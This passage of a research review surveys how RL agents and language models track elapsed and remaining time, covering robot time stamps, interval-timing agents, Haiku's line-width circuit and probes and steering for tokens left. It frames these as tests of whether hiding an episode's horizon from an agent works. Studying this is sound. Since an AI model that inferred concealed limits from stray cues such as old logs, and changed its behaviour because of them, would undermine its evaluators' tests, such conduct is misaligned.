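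Directly changing an agent's clock gives stronger evidence that the agent uses it. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studied a robot model that has to pick up a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 past camera frames, each with a time stamp. Multiplying the time stamps by 1.5 while leaving the frames unchanged cut successes from 47 to 18 out of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. Halving the time stamps made the robot pick up the cube too many times.

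The robot had learned by imitating demonstrations, which proceed at such a steady pace that elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed picks 89% of the time. It used time to judge progress and stopped early because it overestimated how much it had done, not because it expected to be cut off. A version trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes when the robot paused twice for five seconds, because frames from the pauses filled part of its memory.

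Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted a progress probe to their robot model, and it reached an R² of 0.83 on successful runs. The same kind of probe reached 0.69 on the underlying image-and-text model, which had no training on robot actions, so much of the progress information was evidently available from the camera images.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They labelled each square by the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or as one it would never enter again in that episode. These labels, like the number of steps left, are known only once the episode is over. Linear probes on the agent's internal state predicted the labels far better than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues then altered the representations and steered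 the agent into following different plans. A fuller test of whether agents represent remaining time could adapt this method, using remaining time as the label and varying the time limit between episodes.

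## Agents that learn to time an interval

Reveron-Fonseca's LSTM agent kept a step count, but every episode had the same step cap, so a probe could not distinguish steps taken from steps left. Interval-timing experiments, which AI researchers borrowed from psychology and neuroscience, often vary the duration. The agents in these experiments have no clock in their input, unlike Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agents, so they must learn to track time internally.

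*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) adapted a task used with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A "Ready" signal flashes, followed by a "Set" signal after a sample interval of 10 to 100 frames (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent then has to wait equally long before looking at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the sample interval.

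Researchers at DeepMind compared an LSTM agent with a *feedforward* agent, which carries nothing over from one frame to the next. The LSTM agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including new ones inside and outside the range it had trained on.

### A counter that runs up and then down

To look for a clock, Deverett and colleagues reduced the LSTM's 128 cell-state values to their first principal component, the single weighted sum that captures the most variation. It rose steadily from Ready until Set and then fell, returning to its starting level once the agent had waited for the right length of time. If the sample interval is s frames and the component changes at a constant rate r, its height x above the starting level is roughly

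x = r × (frames since Ready), before Set

x = r × (s − frames since Set), after Set

x measures elapsed time before Set and how much longer the agent will wait after Set. Suppose the sample interval is 40 frames in one trial and 80 in another. Twenty frames after Set, the agent has 20 frames left in the first trial and 60 in the second, and x is three times as high in the second. A count of frames since Set would be 20 in both. This difference in x is better evidence that an agent represents time left than any experiment with a fixed cap can provide.

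However, the countdown runs to the agent's own next action, not to a limit imposed on it. An episode ended after 300 seconds or 50 trials, whichever came first, but Deverett and colleagues did not look for a countdown to the end of the episode. They also did not alter the cell state to test whether this would make the agent respond early or late.

### Clocks outside the network

The feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, were too long for the shortest intervals and too short for the longest, and were less accurate on new intervals. It kept time with its eye movements. After Ready, its gaze moved along a fixed path. When Set came, its gaze turned onto a second path that led to the target, and this path was longer for longer sample intervals. The agent could therefore tell how much time had passed from where it was looking. Deverett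 and colleagues call this *autostigmergy*, after stigmergy, a biologists' term for coordination through traces in the environment, such as the scent trails of ants.

Even the LSTM agent's gaze contained some information about time. It stayed near the starting point during the sample interval, then moved steadily towards the target and arrived at about the right moment. A probe given only the gaze position could therefore have partly predicted the time left.

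*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) found a similar pattern in recurrent agents trained to remember a stimulus during a delay and then choose the other stimulus. In one version, the agents could move around an arena while they waited. Their recurrent units carried significant information about location, but not about time separately from location. Many units were still most active at particular moments, so a researcher who did not check location could have mistaken them for a clock.

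An agent can also leave traces and read them later. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an early method that gave a memoryless agent bits it could change and then observe. Three such bits could distinguish eight steps. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) had simple agents search a grid for a goal, with or without a fading trail behind them. An agent with the trail did at least as well as a larger agent without it, although the reward didn't explicitly encourage leaving or following a trail. A fading trail could serve as a clock because its faintness depends on how long ago the agent passed, but the experiment wasn't about timing.

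A test for a hidden horizon therefore has to examine more than the network's memory. Researchers can fit the same probe separately to the current observation, the recent actions and the memory state. If the observation alone predicts elapsed time, that information will still be available to the agent after its memory is erased. Observations include anything the agent can write and read back, such as a coding agent's notes. Researchers can remove these traces, as Martin and colleagues removed the trail, to test whether the agent relied on them.

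### What an untrained network already encodes

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random starting weights while the layers before and after it learned. This agent learned the task as well as the ordinary LSTM agent did, so a random recurrent network can evidently provide a usable clock.

Neuroscientists call cells that fire at particular moments *time cells*, and cells whose activity steadily rises or falls *ramping cells*. Lin, Huang and Richards found that, by the usual criteria, almost all the units in untrained networks were time cells and none were ramping cells. Ramping cells appeared with training, in larger numbers when the task required the agent to compare durations.

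Results like these are why Reveron-Fonseca's probe needed the untrained LSTM as a baseline. In an *untrained-network control*, researchers take the same architecture with its random starting weights, feed it the observations recorded from the trained agent, and fit the same probe. They should use recorded observations because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would see different ones.

The gap between the trained and untrained scores does not measure how much timing information the agent can use. An agent with a frozen LSTM might show almost no gap, yet Deverett and colleagues' frozen-LSTM agent timed intervals very well. Timing information that the architecture provides without training is still a problem for a designer who wants to hide elapsed time.

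The control network should also get its starting weights by the same method as the trained one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained another kind of recurrent network to pick the longest of three stimuli. When its starting weights were designed to compress the past efficiently, its units peaked in an orderly sequence even before training. With random starting weights, the network learned the task about equally well, but its units did not peak in an orderly sequence even after training.

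Lu and colleagues then froze everything except the layers that read the recurrent state. Accuracy was 50.4% with the designed weights and 34.1%, about chance, with the random ones. Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM may have done better because the layers feeding it could still adapt.

Studies of transformers need this control too. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found strong information about token position in a transformer with random, frozen weights and no explicit position signal. Later tokens average over more preceding text, so their vectors vary less.

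Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that tokens close together have similar vectors, which gives another cue to position. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector, where chance is about 0.5. On a digit-reversal task, an untrained network scored 0.49 before its first layer and 0.97 after it. After the sixth and last layer, the untrained network scored 0.99 and the trained network 0.83, so an untrained network can contain a clearer position signal than a trained one.

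### Separating a clock from its use

An agent can also make timing errors while its internal clock is accurate. Lin, Huang and Richards trained agents to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer, and fitted a linear decoder for elapsed time using only the trials the agents got right. The decoder was equally accurate on the trials they got wrong, so a distorted clock probably did not cause the mistakes. Disabling time cells or ramping cells hurt performance no more than disabling randomly chosen units.

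In a further experiment, the policy and the value estimate had separate recurrent networks. In the agents that learned the task, ramping cells were common in the value network and almost absent from the policy network, whose units oscillated instead. Researchers who look for a clock only in the network that chooses actions could therefore miss it.

Lu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for lap number to a network's activations from a single step, to rule out elapsed time as the explanation for the classifier's success. The network had to count laps that varied in length, with random pauses, so different episodes were on different laps at the same step. The classifier still identified the lap number almost perfectly in held-out episodes.

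### Rhythms and rescaled time

Some internal clocks oscillate instead of counting. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM agent with PPO to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. Each episode lasted 20 frames, and the agent received a reward of 1 for each correct mark and -1 for each wrong or missed one. The LSTM's activity oscillated, and its first principal component, which accounted for 56% of the variance, repeated every four steps. Agents trained to mark every two, three or five frames developed oscillations with matching periods.

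The trained agent still earned the maximum reward of 5 when the video was blank, which is good evidence that its clock was internal. But agents trained on blank video from the start never learned the task. An agent may therefore need changing observations to develop a clock, but not to use it afterward.

The rhythm tracks the time since the last mark. Because the interval is fixed, this also determines the time until the next mark, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The rhythm carries almost no information about when the episode ends, since it is the same in the first four frames as in the last four. A probe that read the position in the cycle perfectly would explain less than 4% of the variance in the step number or the number of steps left. Slower signals elsewhere in the network could still track the whole episode. Pednekar and colleagues analysed only the network that chooses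 actions. The value network would be a better place to look, because the number of remaining rewards falls as the episode goes on.

A clock may also measure proportions better than steps. Animals need about the same number of trials to learn a task when all its intervals are stretched by the same factor. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built a memory with a similar property. Its first layer contains units whose activity decays at different fixed rates after a signal. The second layer combines these into units that peak in sequence, at times evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With eight units covering 1 to 1,000 steps, the peaks come at about 1, 2.7, 7.2, 19, 52, 139, 373 and 1,000 steps. Doubling all the intervals shifts the pattern of activity along the units without changing its shape.

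Agents with this memory learned to classify intervals as short or long at a similar speed whether the intervals lasted 30 to 48 steps or 300 to 480, while the learning speed of LSTM agents depended on the scale. In another version, later layers responded to the shape of the pattern but ignored its position. After training at one time scale, these agents performed perfectly at two and four times that scale.

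All of these agents measure elapsed time, but a probe for the exact number of steps could miss their internal representation of it. Researchers should also probe for the logarithm of elapsed time and the fraction of the episode completed.

Kabir and colleagues also report that LSTMs with frozen random weights failed on a 3D version of the task. Fully trained LSTMs failed on it too, so the failure is not good evidence about the effect of freezing the weights, even though it seems to contradict Deverett and colleagues' result.

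### A kitchen with a hidden timer

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of timing tasks in a small grid kitchen. In the first task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts an invisible timer, and delivers the soup once it is ready. Trying to take the soup early has no effect, so an agent can succeed by trying at every step, which is roughly what agents without memory did.

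Recurrent agents with enough memory usually waited. Cooking times ranged from 4 to 24 steps, and the longer the cooking time, the later the agents began to try the oven continuously, though the two times often did not match exactly. Waiting did not increase their reward, because a delivery earned the same amount however often they had tried the oven. For horizon concealment, this suggests that an agent may learn a regular duration even when knowing it brings no extra reward.

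Success on a task with a delay is poor evidence of an internal clock, because agents without memory can also succeed. *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) similarly reports that an agent without an LSTM layer performed its timing task but showed no time-keeping behaviour. *Chronocooked* therefore also counts how many different action sequences an agent uses while it waits, because an agent that always makes the same moves may be using them to keep track of time, as the feedforward agent did with its gaze.

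The second kitchen task is harder to solve without a clock. The oven runs for either a short or a long time, and the agent has to take the soup to the matching counter. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, agents without memory succeeded at the timing part in 8.3% of runs, compared with 98% to 100% for LSTM agents with 125 or 256 memory units. The feedforward agent in Deverett and colleagues' task did much better, perhaps because it could move its gaze across a whole screen, while an agent in a kitchen of at most 15 squares has few positions it can use to track time.

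The second task tests whether agents track elapsed time, because the soup has finished cooking when the agent chooses a counter. In the first task, each agent trained with a single cooking time, so the time since the oven started also determines the time until the soup is ready. Neither task tests whether agents represent the end of the episode. Episodes stopped after at most 200 steps, but a competent agent would deliver the soup long before then and have little reason to track the limit.

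A harder version has several ovens that start at different times. The success rate was 79% with two ovens and about 25% with three. Agents found it harder to time the ovens that the environment started than the one they started themselves. An agent that already has to time several events for its task may therefore track a hidden horizon less well than in a simpler environment.

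## Characters left in a line of text: Claude 3.5 Haiku

The agents in these timing experiments never had to compare their counts with an imposed limit that varied between episodes. Language models have to do this on a small scale when they continue text with a fixed line width. Emails, source code and court rulings often limit the number of characters per line, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict the line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, does this. The model estimates the line width, compares it with the number of characters already on the line, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. The researchers altered these intermediate steps to check that the line breaks changed too.

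### A limit the model has to infer

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at maximum widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. The text doesn't include the width, but each finished line narrows the possibilities, because the words on that line fitted and the next word did not. In one example, they wrapped the opening of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. Adding "fathers" would have made 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, at every width.

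In the notation used for episodes, the line width is T, the number of characters so far is t, and the number left is T − t. Because the width varies, lines with the same t can have different values of T − t. After 42 characters, for example, a line has 3 left if the width is 45 and 108 left if it is 150. Probing can therefore distinguish a representation of t from one of T − t, which was impossible with Reveron-Fonseca's fixed 32-step cap.

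Researchers don't yet know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The two methods can give different estimates. After the first two lines of the Gettysburg Address, the longest line gives the correct width of 40, while a plain average gives 37.

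### Counting the characters

The main example is a short text about a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. It stops partway through the line "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters so far, which leaves 8, but "aluminum" needs 9 with the space before it. The model should therefore start a new line, and it gives this a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it needs 4 characters with the space.

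To find the relevant parts of the network, the researchers used *sparse features*, which are directions in the activations that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. An automatic method finds these directions. An *attribution graph* shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt. Two counting features were active on the word "called". One responds when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters, and the other when it has 45 to 65.

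The model has to compute this count itself because its input consists of tokens, which vary in length. It does so mostly with *attention heads*, the parts of an attention layer that each select earlier tokens and bring information forward from them. One head in the first layer attends to the last line break for about four tokens, while its output corresponds to a count of 5 to 20 characters. After about eight tokens it no longer attends to the line break, and its output corresponds to about 40 characters by default, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads behave similarly but stop attending to the line break at different points. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

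A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not store the count as a single number along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. If the model used one direction, these 150 averages would lie on a straight line, but they lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. From some angles the curve looks like a spiral staircase. A linear probe can read the height on the staircase very well and still miss the rotation, which matters for the next step.

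The count is also less exact than one would expect from the R². Classifiers trained to pick the right count out of 150 were typically off by about 5 characters, while "aluminum" is too long for its line by only one character.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the line width at the line breaks, where a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous break. It represents the current count at the current token. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* compare the two.

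An attention head computes a query vector q from the current token and a key vector k from each earlier token, and it attends most to the tokens for which the dot product q·k is largest. Suppose the model stored the count i and the width w as lengths along straight lines, q = i·a and k = w·b. Then

q·k = i × w × (a·b)

This product only grows as the line gets longer (if a·b is positive), and nothing special happens when i gets close to w. Now suppose the model stores both numbers as angles on a circle, and the head rotates one of them by an amount that corresponds to d characters:

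q = (cos θi, sin θi)

k = (cos θ(w − d), sin θ(w − d))

q·k = cos θ(i − w + d)

The dot product is largest when i = w − d, meaning exactly d characters are left, whatever the width. The head can therefore detect the end of a line of any width with one fixed rotation. A single circle would separate nearby counts poorly, though. If one full turn covers 200 characters, the dot product is still 0.996 when the count is three characters off. Haiku's curve has extra bends in its other dimensions, which make nearby counts easier to tell apart.

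The measurements fit this account. Before the boundary head transforms them, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the transformation, the maximum similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

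The first boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so one head is not enough to tell these distances apart. Two other heads, with different rotations, vary most at other distances, and the sum of the three heads' outputs changes steadily as the end of the line approaches. This sum is the model's representation of characters left, and 92% of its variance lies in two dimensions. The researchers looked for this representation only where fewer than 40 characters remained, so their evidence doesn't cover the whole line.

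### From characters left to a line break

Features that respond to the approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the network and don't depend on the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the model combines them with its prediction of that word. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature responds when the next word would go over the limit. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary feature.

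At about 90% of the network's depth, characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear function can compare them:

score = length of the next word − characters left

A positive score means the word doesn't fit. The score is 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin". Gurnee and colleagues found the plane that separates the two cases in averaged activations, then applied it to real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's prediction of the next word, which can be wrong even when its character count is right.

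### Changing the count and watching the break

The model could carry this information without using it. The researchers tested that possibility in two ways. First, they removed the count's subspace from the activations in one early layer and, for comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count's subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere.

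In the second test they substituted one count for another in the aluminum example. If μ(c) is the average activation at tokens with a count of c, the new activation is

h − μ(42) + μ(c)

They made this change at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers, so that the model's different copies of the count would agree. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both tests gave similar results on the two-dimensional representation of characters left.

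Substituting a different count gives stronger evidence than removing the subspace. Removal can damage a network in many ways, and other features may share the same directions, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Substitution leaves the rest of the activation alone, and the model responds as if the line had a different length. The equivalent test for an agent with a hidden horizon would be to replace "ten steps left" with "eighty steps left" in its activations and see whether it stops tidying up.

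The researchers also disrupted the count by changing only the input text, an effect they call a visual illusion. Some of the counting heads also respond to the symbol pair "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes in a *git diff*, a listing of edits to code. In a diff, it makes sense to count from that mark rather than from the last line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly.

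They then tested 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mainly code symbols and delimiters, badly disrupted that prediction. Insertions that drew more attention away from the line break tended to affect the prediction more. An irrelevant cue can therefore give a model a wrong estimate of its remaining budget, even when the true limit and the text needed to infer it stay the same.

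### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and this went badly. They probed for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, because they hadn't realised that the model keeps character count and line width separate. They also didn't expect to find the width only at the line breaks, and they started with one-dimensional regression probes. They eventually identified the right quantities with the help of sparse features.

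A researcher looking for "steps left" in an agent could make the same mistakes. The agent might represent the limit at one token and the step count at another, and combine them only in a later layer or only when the end is near. If so, a failed probe for steps left would be weak evidence that concealment worked. It would be sensible to also probe for the limit and the elapsed steps separately, including at the tokens where the agent could have learned of the limit.

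Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic did not release its weights. Anthropic retired the model in February 2026 (*Model deprecations*). Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same count in models that anyone can download in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. They then measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe could read the number of characters since the last line break.

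| Model | Best probe R² | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |

The probe works slightly better on the smaller Pythia model, yet the larger one predicts almost twice as many breaks, so a good probe score doesn't seem to guarantee that a model uses the count well. Model size doesn't explain the differences well either. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of breaks, far below the smaller Pythia-410m, and Sinii and Balagansky think that the training data matters more. They describe their probe results as correlational. Since every line had the same maximum width, their probes cannot separate characters used from characters left.

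### Two subspaces that contain the same count

A follow-up paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, November 2026), found causal evidence in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the model's activations for each character count gave a spiral curve much like Haiku's, with 96.8% of the variance in three dimensions. Removing those three dimensions raised the model's average error at a line width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

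They also built a second three-dimensional subspace from three probes, one predicting the count directly and the other two predicting its sine and cosine, as if the count were an angle. These probes were good enough to draw the spiral, yet removing their directions had little effect at widths up to 150. A likely reason is that regression favours directions with little noise, which may not be the directions in which the count varies most, so removing them can leave most of the signal intact. The standard ablation, which removes only the probe's own direction, can therefore fail to change behaviour even if the model relies on the quantity. Researchers who get that result should also try removing the directions found by averaging.

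Todd and colleagues then trained the model to form a cleaner spiral, without any training on where to break lines. The average error across all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the line breaks brought it down to 4.6. But when they copied just the cleaner spiral from the trained model into the original, the error only fell to 12.9, so training on the spiral must have improved something outside it as well. They had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at that layer to recover about two thirds of the gain.

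Their spiral also fit worse on longer lines, explaining 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. A probe fitted to short episodes could fail on long ones in the same way, even if the agent was still tracking time.

The original model's first predicted break came too early about a third of the time. This looks a little like premature wrap-up, but the test could not have detected late breaks, because the text always breaks before the limit.

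### How far this carries over to hidden horizons

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a very similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on tasks other than line breaking. The researchers asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads attend to the requested length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. When the researchers copied in activations from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the final word early. Without this result, line breaking might have seemed a special case because it is so common in training text. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that found it among the 400 main clusters of skills in a language model with only 70 million parameters.

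The same heads work when the prompt gives no length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and then a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. So it had inferred a limit from examples, as Haiku does from earlier lines, and the researchers could alter that limit without changing the count.

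Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where these heads behave as they do near the end of a sentence. Some examples were DNA sequences and table cells, where earlier sequences or rows show the length. Others were tweets quoted in news articles. The article doesn't mention the 280-character limit, and there may be no earlier tweet to compare, so the model must have learned the limit in training. This is the closest parallel here to an agent that has learned a fixed step cap over many training episodes. The evidence is only suggestive, because they chose these examples by hand and did not intervene on them.

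One reason for caution is that a line of 150 characters is only about 33 tokens long, while the coding agents in *SWE-Master* could use up to 108,000. An estimate that is typically off by 5 characters on a short line is little evidence of precision over thousands of steps. The model also gets a new example of the limit at every line break, and it needs them. With only one to three earlier lines, Llama-3.1-8B missed the width by an average of 32.9 characters in the tests by Todd and colleagues. An agent in the middle of an episode usually has no such examples, because its own episode hasn't ended yet. If the designer draws the episode length at a constant hazard, the agent has no fixed limit to infer, however many examples it sees.

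The comparison is much closer when an agent can read records of earlier runs. If its working directory contains six old logs that all stop at step 100, the agent can infer the cap from them, much as a model can infer the line width from finished lines. It then needs only a step count to work out how many steps are left.

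## Tokens left in a model's own answer

In the line-breaking task, Haiku had to fit its words within a limit that came from the text. A language model answering a question usually has no such limit, and its answer ends when it emits an end token. Several research groups have trained probes to predict how many tokens remain before that point, either partway through an answer or before it starts.

Merzouk and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. In two artificial datasets, the model counts up or down between 0 and some number up to 300, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia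 (TriviaQA). They ran 20 of the 21 combinations, omitting only Mistral on trivia.

If an answer has T tokens, then T − t are left after token t. For each token, the researchers joined the residual-stream vectors from all the layers into one vector and fitted a linear probe to predict T − t from it. The probe doesn't receive t as an input, although the activations may encode t.

### A countdown as the score to beat

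The researchers compared the probe with two simpler predictors. One always guesses the median number of tokens left. The other is a countdown, for which they trained a second probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This probe predicts the total length, T̂, and the countdown then subtracts one for every token the model writes:

tokens left = T̂ − t, or 0 once t is larger than T̂

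(This leaves out an offset of one token.) For Llama on GSM8K, the average errors in tokens were:

| Constant median | Countdown from the end of the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|
| 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |

The probe improves on the constant guess by 34 tokens, and the countdown improves on it by 26. Reading the model's internal state once, before the answer starts, and then counting down therefore gives most of the improvement.

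The probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, roughly tied it in two, and lost in five. Two of the losses were on OpenThoughts-1k, the dataset most like the long reasoning that agents do. A single run on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave an error of 32.8 tokens on GSM8K against 85.8 for the constant median, so the result isn't limited to small models.

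Much of the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt comes from fairly obvious cues. On GSM8K, always guessing the median length gives an average error of 58.7 tokens for the total length of Llama's answer, compared with 42.3 for the probe. A regression using only the question's length and words had an error of 50.5, about halfway between the two.

Llama picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get answers of different lengths, and no method that reads only the prompt could predict those lengths perfectly. To measure the effect of this randomness, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each question ten times and predicted the length of each answer from the median of the other nine. That prediction was off by 34.8 tokens on average, so the probe's error of 42.3 tokens is fairly close to the best possible.

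The countdown is a good baseline, but an ideal observer with the same information could beat it. Suppose the model's answers to a question are equally likely to be 100 or 300 tokens long, and the estimate at the end of the prompt is 200. At token 150, the countdown predicts that 50 tokens are left. But an answer that has passed 100 tokens must be the 300-token one, so 150 are left. An observer who knew the two possible lengths could work this out by counting tokens, without any new information from the model.

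Averaging over tokens also puts the countdown at a disadvantage. Long answers contain more tokens, so they count for more in the average, but the estimate at the end of the prompt weights all answers equally. In the example, three quarters of all tokens are in the longer answers, for which an estimate of 200 is too low.

These effects could account for some of the probe's 7-token lead. Merzouk and colleagues conclude from the lead that the model's states add information during the answer, so the estimate is revised as the model writes. That may well be right, but a fairer comparison would fit a flexible function of T̂ and t to the same data and check whether the probe is still more accurate.

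They also ran two shuffled-label controls on Llama and GSM8K. One shuffled the labels across a batch of answers. The other shuffled them only within each answer, so a probe could still learn that some answers are longer than others but not how far along a token was. The errors were 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, against 34.5 for the real probe in the same run, so the real probe's accuracy doesn't come from its flexibility alone. The second control also indicates that information about which answers are long helps little by itself, and that most of the probe's accuracy comes from tracking the position within the answer. A token count would supply a large part of that accuracy.

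### Probes that don't transfer

A probe may learn something specific to its training data. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by training probes on one dataset, scoring them on another, and comparing them with a baseline that always predicts the second dataset's median.

Probes trained on ordinary language beat the constant median on a new dataset in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28, and both times the new dataset was the other counting task. On Llama, for example, the probe trained on counting up had an error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the constant median. This is probably because the prompt of a counting task contains the number that fixes the answer's length, so a probe can do well by reading that number. A trivia question contains no such number.

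Even the successful transfers were often poor. On counting up, the probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 100 tokens, compared with 118 for always predicting the median, but a probe trained on the counting task itself had an error of only 35.

This is a problem for an obvious test of horizon concealment. A researcher might train a probe on an agent with a countdown in its prompt, where the answer is certain to be present, and then apply the probe to an agent whose horizon is hidden. The probe could easily have learned to read the printed number. It would then fail on the second agent even if that agent had worked out the remaining time in another way.

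### A jump at "Wait"

A probe that reads every token can revise its prediction upwards, which a countdown cannot do. Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" when they notice a possible mistake, and more text usually follows. The 7–8B models rarely make mistakes on GSM8K, so Merzouk and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-4B, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 answers. The predicted number of tokens left rose by an average of 72.8 at that word. It fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers, close to the fall of one per token that a perfect prediction would show. Of nearly 8,000 different tokens, "Wait" produced the largest average rise.

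The probe's prediction may jump at "Wait" because the model registers that it has more work to do, or because the probe has learned a large weight for that word. The probe reads all the layers, including the first, which encodes the current token, so it could have learned such a weight if long continuations tend to follow "Wait" in the training data. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. One way to do so would be to compare occurrences of "Wait" that come before long continuations with occurrences that come before short ones. A weight on the word would produce about the same jump in both.

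The predicted number of remaining tokens was also far off in these answers. In one example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 were left. All 55 occurrences were in the half of the answers where the probe did worst, and 53 of them were in the worst quarter.

### Making answers longer or shorter

To test whether the probe's direction affects answer length, Merzouk and colleagues added multiples of it to Llama's activations while the model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. At layer 24 of 32, the strongest negative push they report as usable multiplied the length of a typical answer by 0.65, and the strongest positive push multiplied it by 1.21. Answers averaged 155 tokens with the negative push and 283 with the positive one, compared with 227 without steering. The text remained fairly normal by one measure, the probability that the unsteered model assigns to it,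 but they didn't check whether the answers were still correct.

The results at other layers were messier. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of pushes after seeing all these results.

They also did not steer along a random direction for comparison. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may stop early or never stop. At layer 8, one strong negative push cut the average answer to 22 tokens, and the text was so odd that the unsteered model gave it a very low probability. The effect at layer 24 is harder to explain as disruption, because it is smooth and opposite pushes have opposite effects. But without the random control, it's difficult to say how much of the effect is specific to the probe's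 direction.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how steering might work. The researchers studied open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Linear probes applied just before the reasoning began predicted its length, with correlations above 0.8 in models of various sizes. The researchers then compared activations across the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. For each of the four harder levels, they took the average activations and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were larger for harder problems.

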